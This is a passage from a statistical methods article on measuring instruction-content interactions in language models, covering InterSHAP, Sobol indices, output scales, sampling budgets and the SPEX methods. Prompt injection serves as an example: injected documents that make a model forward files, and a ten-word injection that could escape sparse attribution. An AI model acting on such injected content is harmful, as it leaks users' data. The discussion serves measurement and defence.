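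a = f(I, ∅) − f(∅, ∅)

b = f(∅, C) − f(∅, ∅)

d = f(I, C) − f(I, ∅) − f(∅, C) + f(∅, ∅)

Here a is the effect of the instruction, b is the effect of the content and d is their interaction, all calculated from a four-cell comparison that uses the masks as the alternative inputs. InterSHAP for one prompt is |d| / (|a| + |b| + |d|). The general formula comes from game theory and covers any number of inputs, but each added input doubles the number of masked versions.

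Wenderoth and colleagues mask an input by replacing it with the corresponding input from other cases and averaging the results, which is close to the averaging in EMAP. With enough replacements, f(I, ∅) becomes the mean for the instruction and f(∅, ∅) becomes the grand mean, so a, b and d are the functional ANOVA effects.

InterSHAP still gives different percentages from the Sobol indices, because it adds absolute values and they add squares. In the summarise/translate table, the interaction makes up 25% of the absolute effects and 17% of the variance. The percentage for a single case can also mislead. In the three-by-three example, the third pair has the smallest interaction of the three real pairs (0.2). It still has the highest InterSHAP (67%), because its main effects are close to zero.

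For a whole dataset, Wenderoth and colleagues average each quantity over all the cases before taking absolute values, so that opposite effects cancel and don't inflate the score. But functional ANOVA main effects average zero by construction, and this version of InterSHAP is 100% for the three real pairs in the example. Their experiments avoid this problem because they decompose the highest class probability, which in their two-class tests rises from about 0.5 with both inputs masked to about 0.8 or more with both present. With the log-odds of one fixed answer, an analyst should take absolute values or squares before averaging.

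Wenderoth and colleagues also ran EMAP on the same networks. The two measures agreed when the correct label was the exclusive-or of the two inputs. InterSHAP was 98.0%, and projection lowered F1 by 43.5 points. When the labels were random, InterSHAP was 57.8%, but projection lowered F1 by 0.6 points. The network had learned to combine its inputs, but it scored no better than chance, so removing the interactions could hardly lower its score. For a network predicting patients' deaths from hospital records, InterSHAP was 11.0%, and projection raised F1 by 0.8 points.

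Computing EMAP's projection and residuals requires no labelled data. Wenderoth and colleagues count the need for labels among EMAP's weaknesses, but this applies only to the accuracy comparison.

### InterSHAP in 2026

Most recent work with InterSHAP uses it to check training methods meant to make a network combine its inputs more. *MSCR* (Chen, Wen and colleagues, 2026) trains networks on video and sound with a penalty for relying too heavily on either. *Multimodal Information Interactions Bottleneck for Multimodal Self-Supervised Learning* (Wen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) adds a training objective for information that only the combination of inputs provides. Both found higher InterSHAP scores with the new method, as did *InfMasking* (2026) in a similar comparison.

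| Study | Dataset | InterSHAP, baseline | InterSHAP, new method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chen and colleagues | CREMA-D | 5.2% | 10.3% |
| Chen and colleagues | AVE | 4.7% | 9.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | UCF101 | 12.1% | 18.2% |
| Wen and colleagues | UR-FUNNY | 5.8% | 7.3% |
| Wen and colleagues | MIMIC | 1.3% | 2.5% |
| *InfMasking* | MUTE | 0.3% | 8.9% |
| *InfMasking* | MAMI | 3.8% | 6.7% |

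Accuracy also rose in the study by Chen and colleagues, by one to two points on the three datasets. They also counted how often the network was right when separate predictors for video and sound were both wrong. On CREMA-D, a test of recognising emotions, this rate rose from 5.9% to 10.0%. The increase is suggestive evidence of interactions, but an additive model can also be right when both predictors are wrong. Suppose the sound predictor gives three emotions probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the video predictor gives them 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5. If the second emotion is correct, both predictors are wrong, but a model that averages their probabilities is right.

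Small test sets are a problem for these comparisons. Wen and colleagues repeated their training with 15 random seeds and found statistically significant increases on the two datasets in the table. On two others, with 686 and 138 test cases, the estimates were too noisy to compare methods. The larger, MOSI, is one of the two datasets on which *HRIL* (2026) reports the highest average InterSHAP for its own method.

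Better predictions don't always come with more interaction. In *Quantifying Cross-Modal Interactions in Multimodal Glioma Survival Prediction via InterSHAP*, Swift, Ye and O'Reilly (2026) compared four networks that predict the survival of brain-tumour patients from tissue images and gene activity. The weakest network ranked a random pair of patients correctly 64% of the time and had the highest InterSHAP, 4.8%. The other three were correct 81% or 82% of the time, with InterSHAP scores between 3.0% and 4.5%. The paper's formulas would give 33% for a pure exclusive-or, but its own check reports 99.7%, so its percentages are safer to compare with each other than with those from other studies.

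Swift and colleagues also varied the mask, the data that replaces a missing input. For one network, InterSHAP was 3.0% when the mask was the dataset average, 3.5% when it was another patient's data, and 12.1% when it was zeros. They attribute the 12.1% to feeding the network inputs unlike any real data. For a prompt, the closest equivalent to using zeros is deleting the instruction or the document. If a model is told to summarise a document that isn't there, its response may be a request for the document or a summary of an invented one, and neither is a neutral baseline. Other real instructions and contents are safer masks, but they require more model calls.

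## Which measure of the output should be decomposed?

A language model returns text, so the analyst has to choose how to score it, and this choice can create an interaction, hide one or reverse its sign. Five kinds of score are worth comparing: the log-odds of two answers, the probability of a particular string, whether the model took some action, a judge's rating, and an embedding (a list of numbers representing the text's meaning).

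### What each score can miss

The log-odds between two answers is a suitable measure for questions with one-word answers. *Model Hypnosis* uses it, for example, to measure whether a model prefers the number 5 or the number 7. The log-odds can't be read from next-token scores for reasoning models, because they write out intermediate steps before they answer. For these models, *Model Hypnosis* estimates the log-odds from the answers in thousands of sampled replies.

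The log-odds between two answers don't reflect how often the model gives any other reply. If a model answers "yes" 2% of the time and "no" 1% of the time, and otherwise refuses, its log-odds of "yes" against "no" are about 0.7. A model that answers "yes" 67% of the time and "no" 33% of the time has about the same log-odds. The reasoning models in *Model Hypnosis* gave one of the two permitted answers at least 98% of the time, so the problem was minor there.

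Scoring only the first token or two of a longer answer can misrepresent the whole answer. A reply that begins "George Washington" may go on to name the first US president or the scientist George Washington Carver, an example from *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026). Different openings can also lead to the same answer. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) includes a test of a Gemma 4 model on school maths problems. The model put nearly all its probability on one first token, yet it answered correctly almost as often when forced to start with a different one.

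The alternative is to score the whole string, usually by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, which gives the log-probability of the string. *DeltaTrace* (2026), a method for tracing a reply back to parts of the prompt, scores a stored reply this way under the original prompt and an altered one. Such a score misses paraphrases. If a model switches from "I have sent the file" to "Done", the score for the first sentence falls although the behaviour is the same. The result can also depend on which cell of the table supplied the stored reply. Nguyen (2026) argues in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* that rescoring the original reply and generating a new one answer different questions.

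For a model that can operate other software through tool calls, the score can be 1 if the model took a given action and 0 if it didn't. This is the closest of the five measures to actual harm, but the action has to be defined carefully. If the user asked for an email anyway, the analyst can't learn anything from the call to the email tool alone and has to check the recipient. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses one benchmark that counts any call to the attacker's tool and another that checks whether the attacker's goal was met. The action may also come many steps after the model reads the content, so an analyst who records only the first reply can miss it.

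For open-ended replies, an analyst can ask a judge, often a second language model, for a mark out of ten. Subtracting marks assumes that every step on the scale is the same size. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2025) examines this assumption in surveys of people and calculates how uneven the steps would have to be to overturn a result. The same check would be useful for a judge's marks. In the first section, the strong and weak CVs got 8 and 5 under the lenient instruction and 6 and 3 under the strict one, so the effects are additive on this scale. If the step from 7 to 8 is twice as large as the others, leniency raises the strong CV by three units and the weak one by two, and an interaction appears.

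Birnbaum (1974) faced this problem when asking people to rate how likeable someone described by two adjectives would be. The adjectives interacted in the ratings, but uneven use of the rating scale could have caused the interaction. Birnbaum therefore also asked people to judge the difference in likeableness between two of these descriptions. The order of those judgements was inconsistent with additive models, which is good evidence that the interaction was real.

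An embedding requires no list of expected answers, which helps when replies are long. But the vector index from the section on functional ANOVA does not use covariances between coordinates, as *Sensitivity indices for multivariate outputs* (2013) points out. A property that shifts many coordinates together, perhaps the language of the reply, is therefore counted once for each coordinate and can dominate the shares of variance. A changed account number in a payment may barely move the embedding.

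### The same behaviour on four scales

Suppose a model's log-odds of forwarding a file are −4, and a certain instruction and a certain document each add 3. The next table gives the scores on four scales, with the interaction share computed using equal weights.

| Output score | Neither | Instruction only | Document only | Both | Four-cell comparison | Interaction share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
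| Log-odds | −4 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 0% |
| Probability | 0.018 | 0.269 | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0.36 | 8% |
| Log-probability | −4.02 | −1.31 | −1.31 | −0.13 | −1.52 | 7% |
| More likely action (1 = forward) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 33% |

The interaction is zero in log-odds, positive in probability and negative in log-probability. The first addition of 3 to the log-odds raises the probability by 25 percentage points. The second raises it by 61, because it takes the probability past 50%, where it changes fastest. The log-probability flattens out as the probability approaches 100%, so the second addition raises it by less than the first. *Interaction Testing in Variation Analysis* (2024) therefore defines "no interaction" separately for probabilities, log-probabilities and log-odds.

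Rahman (2015) notes in *The f-Sensitivity Index* that Sobol indices stay the same under a rescaling of the output only if it multiplies by a constant and adds a constant. Converting marks out of ten to percentages therefore leaves the indices unchanged, but taking logarithms can change them.

Nguyen measured a related effect in a language model by tracing each token of the answers to 120 questions back to the tokens of the prompt. The test used three scores for each answer token: its probability, its log-probability and its logit, the raw number that the model computes before converting to probabilities. The three scores ranked the prompt tokens differently, with rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.62, where 1 would mean identical rankings. This shows that the choice of scale matters in practice, although the test ranked single tokens and did not measure interaction shares.

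### Which interactions can a change of scale remove?

Statisticians call an interaction removable if the scores can be made additive by a rescaling that keeps them in the same order. The interaction in the four probabilities is removable, since converting them to log-odds removes it.

Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, explained the problem to memory researchers with a made-up experiment. People recall less after 20 seconds than after 5, and the drop is larger in one condition than in the other. The probability of recall measures only indirectly how much information people have retained, so the larger drop may not mean that they forget faster in that condition. Loftus drew four possible curves relating recall probability to retained information. Two preserve the interaction, one removes it and one reverses it.

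No rescaling can remove a reversal of direction. With the nursing post in the first section, the nurse's CV scored 9 and the accountant's 2. With the accounting post, they scored 3 and 8. If g is any order-preserving rescaling, the four-cell comparison becomes

[g(9) − g(2)] − [g(3) − g(8)]

The first bracket is positive and the second is negative, so the result is positive whatever g is. The Lisbon and Oslo questions also produce a reversal, so their interaction exists on every scale too.

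In a two-by-two table with equal weights, the variance shares show whether there is a reversal. Swapping the contents has an effect in the same direction under both instructions only if the content's share is larger than the interaction's, and the same goes for swapping the instructions. An interaction is therefore always removable if its share is smaller than that of either main effect. *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014) concludes more broadly that the smallest of the three effects is always uninterpretable, even if it is a main effect.

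*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) adds a borderline category, in which one input has no effect at one level of the other. The summarise/translate table is an example, because both instructions score −4 with the clean document. Rescaling preserves ties, so it cannot remove this interaction. But it could if the true scores were −3.9 for summarising and −4 for translating.

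A complete override has the same borderline form if the instruction affects the score when the document is clean but not when it contains an injection. However, scores that look equal under the injection are weak evidence of an override, because two probabilities near 0 or 1 can look equal when their log-odds are far apart. Wagenmakers and colleagues introduced the borderline category partly to stop researchers from claiming a nonremovable interaction based on a condition that was too easy or too hard. Of the 66 interactions they classified from one year of a psychology journal, only four were clearly nonremovable.

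In larger tables, an interaction can be nonremovable even without a reversal. Loftus gives this example, with probabilities as scores:

| | Content a | Content b | Content c |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instruction r | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| Instruction q | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Instruction p | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

The row and column factors in Loftus's table are unnamed. Scores rise from left to right in every row and fall from top to bottom in every column. Suppose an order-preserving rescaling made the table additive, so that each score was the sum of a row number (r, q or p, from top to bottom) and a column number (a, b or c, from left to right). Since 0.70 is more than 0.65, r + b > q + c. Since 0.45 is more than 0.35, q + a > p + b. Adding the two inequalities and cancelling b and q gives r + a > p + c. But the score for r and a is 0.50, and the score for p and c is 0.55, so no such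 rescaling exists. If the bottom-right score were 0.40 instead of 0.55, there would be no contradiction and the interaction would be removable.

This test is called double cancellation. It applies to any choice of three rows and three columns, so a table of 30 instructions and 30 contents has about 16 million such tests. In principle a single failure rules out an additive rescaling, but when scores are noisy some tests will fail by chance.

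Statistical significance doesn't show whether an interaction is removable. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) demonstrates this with 1,000 simulated data points whose logarithms are additive apart from noise. The interaction is significant in the raw data but not in the logarithms.

### Log-odds or probabilities?

One option is to measure the output on the scale where the model adds contributions together, as Swift and colleagues did in their study of brain-tumour patients. Their networks output a log-risk, and the Cox model, a standard statistical model of survival, multiplies a baseline risk by the exponential of that log-risk. Contributions that add in log-risk therefore multiply in risk. Swift and colleagues computed InterSHAP on the log-risk because the exponential would have mixed the interactions the network had learned with the multiplication built into the Cox model.

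Their own hypothetical patient shows how much the choice of scale matters. The tissue images alone raise the log-risk by 0.4, gene activity alone raises it by 0.6, and the two together raise it by 1.05. The interaction is therefore 0.05, about 5% of the total rise. If the log-risks are exponentiated first, the interaction is 0.54, or 29% of the total rise in risk.

A similar argument favours log-odds for language models. The log-odds between two tokens are the difference between their logits, and the formula that turns logits into probabilities is the same for every prompt. If an interaction appears in the probabilities but not in the log-odds, it comes from that formula.

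Log-odds also remain sensitive when a model is nearly certain. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) proves that the gradient of the log-probability shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches 1, while the gradient of the log-odds does not. At a probability of 99%, a small increase in log-odds adds only a hundredth as much to the log-probability. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) trains a method to find the parts of a model responsible for an answer. Of the three training targets it compares, the logit difference generally worked best. Both findings concern tracing outputs to their causes, so they support log-odds for variance shares only by analogy.

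The case for decomposing probabilities, or rates of action, is that they track the number of incidents. Raising the chance of a wrongly forwarded file from one in a million to one in 10,000 adds 4.6 to the log-odds, and so does raising it from 9% to 91%. Over a million emails, the first change causes 99 more incidents and the second more than 800,000. *Model Hypnosis* also notes that log-odds can change a lot without changing a model's usual answer when the starting probability is near 0 or 1.

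Berrington de González and Cox (2007), in *Interpretation of interaction*, put interpretability ahead of additivity. In one of their examples, a study of lung cancer, the risk was 10.2 times as high with asbestos exposure alone, 21.7 times with smoking alone and 43.1 times with both, compared with neither. If the effects multiplied, the risk with both would be 221 times as high, so the interaction is large and negative on a logarithmic scale. If they added, it would be 30.9 times as high, and the observed 43.1 did not differ from that by a statistically significant amount.

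That study was meant to find out whether asbestos workers needed special help to stop smoking. If the risks are additive, that suggests they don't, because smoking then causes about as many extra cancers per thousand asbestos workers as per thousand other people. The decision depends on the number of extra cancers, so a logarithmic scale would have been the wrong choice.

A security team is in a similar position. In the file-forwarding example, the document adds 25 percentage points to the chance of a leak under one instruction and 61 under the other. That interaction is removable, but the document still causes more additional leaks under the second instruction. Log-odds are the better default for studying how a model combines its inputs, and probabilities or action rates are better for estimating harm.

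### What to report with an interaction share

Nguyen proposes that any claim tracing a model's output to its inputs should specify the score, what stays fixed, the output in question, the process that generates it and the inputs eligible for credit. An interaction share needs most of the same information and some of its own. A report of one must state:

- The output score and its scale, with the exact answers, target string, definition of the action, judge's instructions or embedding model.
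- Whether the analyst scored a fixed reply or generated a new one for each prompt, and whether any probabilities are exact or estimated from samples.
- The instructions and contents, their weights, and the version of the model.
- The mean, the total variance and the signed effects.
- Whether any effect reverses direction, and what the share is on at least one other plausible scale. Wagenmakers and colleagues recommend trying several.

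## How many model calls does a reliable estimate take?

A few thousand model calls are often enough to estimate an interaction share of 10% or more. The number needed rises steeply if replies to the same prompt vary a lot by chance, or if only a few combinations produce the interaction. Some ways of arranging the calls also waste most of them.

### Grids and random samples

The simplest design is a full grid, the kind of table that EMAP uses. The model runs r times on each of n instructions with each of m contents, which takes n × m × r calls. Fifty instructions and 50 contents take 7,500 calls at three runs per pair, and 500 of each take 250,000 at one run per pair.

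Engineers who decompose the variance of computer simulations usually draw random samples instead. Their standard method, pick-freeze, runs the model on pairs of prompts that share one input. If the two prompts share an instruction but have independently drawn contents, the covariance of their scores is Var(f_I), and dividing it by the total variance gives S_I. According to *On-line Pick-Freeze Mirror algorithm for Sensitity Analysis* (2025), with N pairs per index, estimating one index takes 2N calls and estimating K indices takes (K + 1)N, because all K can use the same N starting prompts.

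Puy and colleagues describe a larger scheme, due to Andrea Saltelli and others, that also gives total indices. It starts from two independent draws, (I, C) and (I′, C′), and swaps one input at a time from the second into the first. For two inputs, the swaps produce (I′, C) and (I, C′), so each round of sampling uses exactly the prompts of a four-cell comparison. N rounds cost 4N calls. Two of the formulas are

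S_I = mean of f(I′, C′) × [f(I′, C) − f(I, C)] / Var(f)

T_I = mean of [f(I, C) − f(I′, C)]² / (2 Var(f))

The formula for S_I comes from Saltelli and colleagues. Its term f(I′, C′) shares an instruction with f(I′, C) but nothing with f(I, C), so the difference between the two products averages Var(f_I). The formula for T_I comes from Michiel Jansen. It compares two prompts with the same content, so any difference between their scores comes from the instruction, alone or in combination with the content.

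### The four-call estimator

The same four calls also give the interaction directly. Let D be the four-cell comparison for two independently drawn instructions and two independently drawn contents:

D = f(I, C) − f(I′, C) − f(I, C′) + f(I′, C′)

Now replace each score by its mean, main effects and interaction. The mean appears twice with a plus sign and twice with a minus sign, so it cancels. Each main effect appears once with each sign and cancels too. This leaves

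D = f_IC(I, C) − f_IC(I′, C) − f_IC(I, C′) + f_IC(I′, C′)

Square this and average. Each of the four squares averages Var(f_IC). The cross-products average zero, because any two of the four cells differ in at least one independently drawn input, and f_IC averages zero over either input when the other is fixed. Therefore

mean of D² = 4 Var(f_IC)

and D²/4 is an unbiased estimate of the interaction variance. In the summarise/translate table, two random draws pick different instructions half the time and different contents half the time. D is therefore ±4 in a quarter of cases and zero in the rest. Its mean square is 4, which gives the correct interaction variance of 1.

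The general result comes from Liu and Owen (2006), in *Estimating Mean Dimensionality of Analysis of Variance Decompositions*. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) restates it for interactions among any number of inputs. If a prompt has a third part, such as a system message, the experimenter can draw that part at random for each comparison and use the same draw in all four cells. D²/4 then estimates the instruction-content interaction plus the three-way interaction.

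### Chance looks like interaction

Suppose sampling the replies adds independent noise of variance t to every score. The noise from the four calls adds 4t to the variance of D, so D²/4 averages Var(f_IC) + t. An experiment with one run per cell cannot separate Var(f_IC) from t.

The error can be large. In the summarise/translate example with single yes-or-no replies, the interaction accounts for 19% of the variance and chance for 32%. With one run per cell, both would be counted as interaction, giving an estimate of 51%.

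In classical statistics the confusion is usually reversed, and interaction is counted as error. Gelman, a statistician at Columbia University, analyses a table of five treatments at eight airports with one measurement for each pair, and notes that the interaction becomes part of the error term. The leftover variation is the same quantity whether it is labelled interaction or error.

The remedy is to repeat prompts. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) studied benchmarks in which language models mark other models' replies, and ran each combination of system, question and judge three times. At first the repeats were useless because the service that passed on the requests had stored earlier responses. It returned an identical copy in 99.8% of cells, so the noise appeared to be zero. Anand discovered this because the logs recorded an identifier for each response. Anyone repeating prompts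 through a commercial service should make the same check.

Averaging r genuine runs per cell reduces the noise variance from t to t/r, and the spread within cells gives an estimate of t. For a full n × m grid, the residual variance is the sum of squared residuals from the additive projection of the cell averages, divided by (n − 1)(m − 1). It has expected value Var(f_IC) + t/r, so subtracting t/r gives an unbiased estimate of the interaction variance.

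Kunievsky and Evans (2026), in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs*, faced the same problem when they split the variance of numerical answers into parts due to the user's intent, the wording of the request and chance. Each wording in their design belongs to only one intent, so the design has no instruction-content interaction, but noise inflates the differences between cell averages in the same way. Chance made up about 46% of the variance. With five responses per cell, 9% of the variance would therefore be noise that appears as differences between prompts, and with 25 responses this would fall to 2%. As a rough rule, they consider uncorrected calculations stable only if most cells have at least 20 to 30 responses.

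Their correction was to fit a statistical model that estimates all the variance components together and pulls noisy cell averages towards the overall mean. With this model, cutting the responses from 25 to 5 per cell changed each of the three shares by at most 0.6 percentage points.

Another option is to read the probabilities of the permitted answers directly instead of sampling. Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, did this for 11 models rating 189 interviews. Some noise remained because results depended slightly on which prompts the computer processed together. On a scale from 0 to 24, rerunning a set of prompts changed the score by a median of 0.003 points and a maximum of 0.68.

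The next table compares the designs. The last column applies to sampled replies and matters little if the scores are exact probabilities.

| Design | Size | Calls | Separates chance from interaction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full grid | 50 × 50, one run | 2,500 | No |
| Full grid | 50 × 50, three runs | 7,500 | Yes |
| Full grid | 500 × 500, one run | 250,000 | No |
| Pick-freeze, S_I and S_C only | 1,000 rounds | 3,000 | No |
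| Four-call estimator | 1,000 rounds | 4,000 | No |
| Four-call estimator, two runs | 1,000 rounds | 8,000 | Yes |

Repeats use calls that could have gone to new prompts, so for a fixed total number of calls, the number of cells is proportional to 1/r. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the squared error of the estimate is proportional to r × (Var(f_IC) + t/r)², which is smallest when r = t / Var(f_IC). If the noise variance is three times the interaction variance, three runs per cell are about right. If the noise variance is smaller than the interaction variance, most cells need only one run, though some need a second to estimate t.

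### Slow convergence and negative estimates

All these estimates improve slowly as calls are added. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) notes that the mean squared error of the pick-freeze estimators is inversely proportional to the sample size, so halving the width of a confidence interval takes four times as many calls.

Small indices are hard to estimate from covariances. For roughly normal scores and an index near zero, N pairs give a standard error of about 1/√N, or 0.03 with 1,000 pairs. If the true index is 0.01, that error makes the estimate negative more than a third of the time, even though a share of variance cannot be negative. Computing the interaction share as 1 − S_I − S_C has the same weakness, because the errors in the two large indices carry over to the small remainder.

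Squares work better. Owen's *Better estimation of small Sobol' sensitivity indices* (2012) describes an unbiased estimator that averages squares, so it cannot be negative, and when the index is small the quantities being squared are typically small too. *Fast pick-freeze estimation of Sobol' sensitivity maps using basis expansions* (2024) uses Jansen's formula for total indices and points out that its numerator can't be negative either. The four-call estimator has the same advantage. If D is roughly normal and there is no noise, 1,000 comparisons estimate the interaction variance with a standard error of about 4.5% of its value, however small it is. (For first-order indices, where the usual estimate is a covariance, *Nested Simulation Methods* describes another of Owen's estimators, which suits indices below 0.1 and uses four sets of inputs instead of two.)

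Subtracting the noise variance means that estimates can be negative again. If the noise variance t is ten times the interaction variance and each cell has one run, the standard error from 1,000 comparisons rises from 4.5% of the interaction variance without noise to 49%, even if t is known exactly. A negative estimate then means the experiment was too small to distinguish the interaction from zero, and the analyst should report it with its interval. Replacing negative estimates with zero before averaging over several models or tasks would bias the average upwards.

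Rare interactions also take more calls to estimate. If D is normally distributed, a standard error of 10% takes 200 comparisons, or 800 calls. If D is zero in 99 comparisons out of 100 and large in the other, the same precision takes 9,900 comparisons, or almost 40,000 calls. A test set with few injected documents can easily have this problem.

Estimating a Sobol index is often said to take 10,000 model calls. Iooss and Lemaître (2014), in *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods*, write that in common practice it can take that many to estimate one input's index with an uncertainty of 10%. Le Gratiet, Marelli and Sudret (2016), in *Metamodel-based sensitivity analysis*, give a range from thousands to hundreds of thousands of runs. Both papers are about engineering simulations. Iooss and Lemaître's main example calculates whether a river will overflow a dyke from eight numbers, including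 the flow rate and the height of the dyke, and it always gives the same answer for the same inputs.

For language models, the figure is too high for a broad interaction measured with exact log-odds and too low for a rare one measured with sampled replies. Engineers also save calls with techniques that don't carry over directly, because they rely on numerical inputs and emails have no natural order or spacing. Iooss and Lemaître say that spreading the sample points evenly can sometimes cut the number of runs by a factor of ten. Le Gratiet and colleagues fit a formula that is quick to compute to a limited number of runs, then decompose the formula instead of the original model. *Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) uses rank statistics to estimate all the first-order indices from one ordinary sample.

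### A worked budget

Suppose a judge scores each reply out of ten, and the experimenter wants to estimate the interaction variance to within 0.1. The figures below are invented, and the intervals are 95% intervals for roughly normal scores.

A pilot with 15 instructions, 15 contents and two runs per cell takes 450 calls. The variance within cells is 1.5 and the residual variance of the cell averages is 1.25. The interaction variance is therefore 1.25 − 1.5/2 = 0.5, with an interval from about 0.2 to 0.8. The variance within cells is three times the interaction variance, so the main experiment should use three runs per cell. Reaching the target then takes about 900 cells, which is a grid of 30 instructions and 30 contents, or 2,700 calls.

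In the main experiment, the variance within cells is 1.53 and the residual variance is 0.99, so the interaction variance is 0.99 − 1.53/3 = 0.48, give or take 0.10. If the main effects have variances of 1.1 for the instruction and 1.9 for the content, the interaction accounts for 0.48/3.48, or 14%, of the variance not due to chance.

The interval for the share runs from about 9% to 19%, which is wider than the precision of the interaction estimate suggests. Most of the uncertainty comes from the main effects. A variance estimated from 30 instructions has a standard error of 26% of its value, and repeating the same prompts does not reduce it.

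Anand found a similar limit with judges. On the benchmark MT-Bench, two judges marking 30 questions were as reliable as one judge marking 77. For a slightly higher reliability target, no number of questions was enough with a single judge, because judges favoured different systems and adding questions could not average out that difference.

One remedy is to split the grid into four separate blocks, each with its own 15 instructions and 15 contents. With three runs per cell, this still takes 2,700 calls but includes 60 instructions and 60 contents. In the example, it narrows the interval for the share from about five percentage points either way to about four. The smallest possible blocks, the two-by-two comparisons of the four-call estimator, give the most variety. But each requires two new instructions, which someone usually has to write, whereas contents are often plentiful.

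The interval of 0.10 also assumes that the interactions in different cells are unrelated. If the whole interaction is instead the product of one property of the instruction and one property of the content, each normally distributed, the 900 cells contain only 30 independent values of each property, and the standard error rises from 11% of the interaction variance to about 37%. To allow for this, the analyst can resample whole instructions and whole contents, recalculate the share each time and use the spread of the results as the interval. Kunievsky and Evans do something similar for their design, resampling tasks, then prompts within tasks, then responses.

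### Prompts with many segments

Once we know that the instruction and the content interact, we still have to find which sentences are responsible. A prompt with 100 sentences has 4,950 pairs and about 75 million groups of five, too many to test one by one. Two related methods, SPEX and ProxySPEX, rely on sparsity, the tendency for only a few of these groups to matter.

Both methods study one prompt at a time by masking some of its segments (words or sentences) and scoring the result. A prompt with n segments has 2^n masked versions. Each version's score is a sum of Fourier coefficients, one for each group of segments, and each coefficient is added or subtracted depending on whether an even or odd number of its group's segments is masked. If every version has equal weight, this is functional ANOVA with two settings per segment, and the square of a coefficient is the variance due to its group.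 The interaction variance is the sum of these squares over all groups that include both instruction and content segments. It describes variation across masked versions of one prompt, not across the real prompts in a grid.

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, find the large coefficients in three steps:

1. They wire each segment at random to some of eight switches and run all 256 settings. This merges the 2^n coefficients into 256 sums. If few coefficients are large, most sums contain at most one of them.
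2. They rerun the settings with the masking of certain segments reversed. A reversal flips the sign of a coefficient if its group contains an odd number of the reversed segments, so the pattern of flips identifies the group. An error-correcting code determines which segments to reverse, so that the method can tolerate some wrong signs.
3. They use the coefficients found so far to untangle sums that contain more than one, drawing on three independent wirings.

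The number of calls grows with the logarithm of the number of segments, so going from 100 to 1,000 segments raises it by only half. But the number is already high at 100 segments, about 20,000 calls according to *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025).

ProxySPEX needs far fewer calls because it makes a stronger assumption, that interactions are hierarchical. Butler and colleagues observed that this tends to be true in language models; if three segments matter together, pairs of them usually matter too. Boosted decision trees, a standard machine-learning method that adds up many small trees, learn such patterns from little data. ProxySPEX masks segments at random, fits the trees to the model's scores and calculates the trees' Fourier coefficients. About 200 coefficients were enough to keep nearly all of the accuracy. For n segments, the experiments used between 2 and 8 times n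 log₂ n masks, which is about 1,300 to 5,300 calls for 100 segments.

Both teams measured accuracy as the share of variance explained on new random masks. SPEX was up to 20% more accurate than methods that score each segment separately, and ProxySPEX was roughly 15% to 25% more accurate than those methods. ProxySPEX matched SPEX with about a tenth of the calls but was only three to five times faster. In one test, a question came with 128 sentences from Wikipedia, and the strongest three-way interaction SPEX found was among the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer. The language models in these accuracy tests had at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

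Kang and colleagues warn that SPEX can fail when interactions are not sparse. ProxySPEX can fail even when interactions are sparse. Its trees did poorly in a simulation with ten interactions of five segments each and no smaller interactions inside them. The evidence for hierarchy is also somewhat circular, because Butler and colleagues measured it in the sparse approximations that SPEX produced.

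A prompt injection could break the assumptions of sparsity and easy sampling. Suppose an injection has ten words and works only if all ten are present. If each word is a segment, the effect spreads over 1,023 equally small coefficients, and only one random mask in 1,024 leaves the injection intact. An experiment with 5,300 masks would include about five successful attacks, and an approximation that missed them all could still explain nearly all of the variance. Masking whole sentences avoids the problem if the injection is a single sentence, because half the masks then leave it intact.

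## What goes wrong when instructions and content are correlated?

Functional ANOVA requires the instruction and the content to be independent, but in ordinary use they rarely are. People send code with "fix this bug" and articles with "summarise this". An analyst who applies the usual formulas to a log of such requests can get a negative interaction share, or find an interaction in a model that has none.

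### How dependence distorts the shares

Suppose a number I describes each instruction, a number C describes each content, and the output score is f = I + C. Both I and C follow a standard normal distribution. The function is additive, so its interaction share should be zero.

If I and C have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the score is 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 3. The contents that come with a given instruction average 0.5 × I, so the average score for that instruction is 1.5 × I, which has a variance of 2.25. The instruction's first-order index is therefore 2.25/3 = 0.75. The content's index is the same, so the two sum to 1.5, which leaves −0.5 for the interaction.

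Il Idrissi, Chabridon and Iooss (2021) explain the problem with a Venn diagram in *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis*. One region is the variance that only the first input explains, another is the variance that only the second explains, and the overlap is the variance that either could explain. For I + C, the regions are 25%, 25% and 50%. Each first-order index includes the overlap, so the sum of the indices counts it twice.

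A negative interaction share is at least recognizable as an error. With a correlation of −0.5, however, each first-order index is 0.25, which leaves a plausible interaction share of +0.5 even though there is no interaction.

Dependence can also hide an interaction. If the score is f = I × C and the inputs are independent, both main effects are zero and the interaction share is 1. With a correlation of 0.5, an instruction value far from zero usually comes with a content value of the same sign, so the product tends to be large and positive, and the instruction alone predicts part of the score. Each first-order index rises to 0.4, and the remainder falls to 0.2.

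Correlation also distorts the effects themselves, as Owen and Prieur (2016) show in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*. If the output is I + C, and I and C have a correlation of 0.5, subtracting the main effects 1.5 × I and 1.5 × C leaves −0.5 × I − 0.5 × C. By the usual definition this remainder is the interaction, even though it is a sum of an instruction part and a content part.

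### Generalised decompositions

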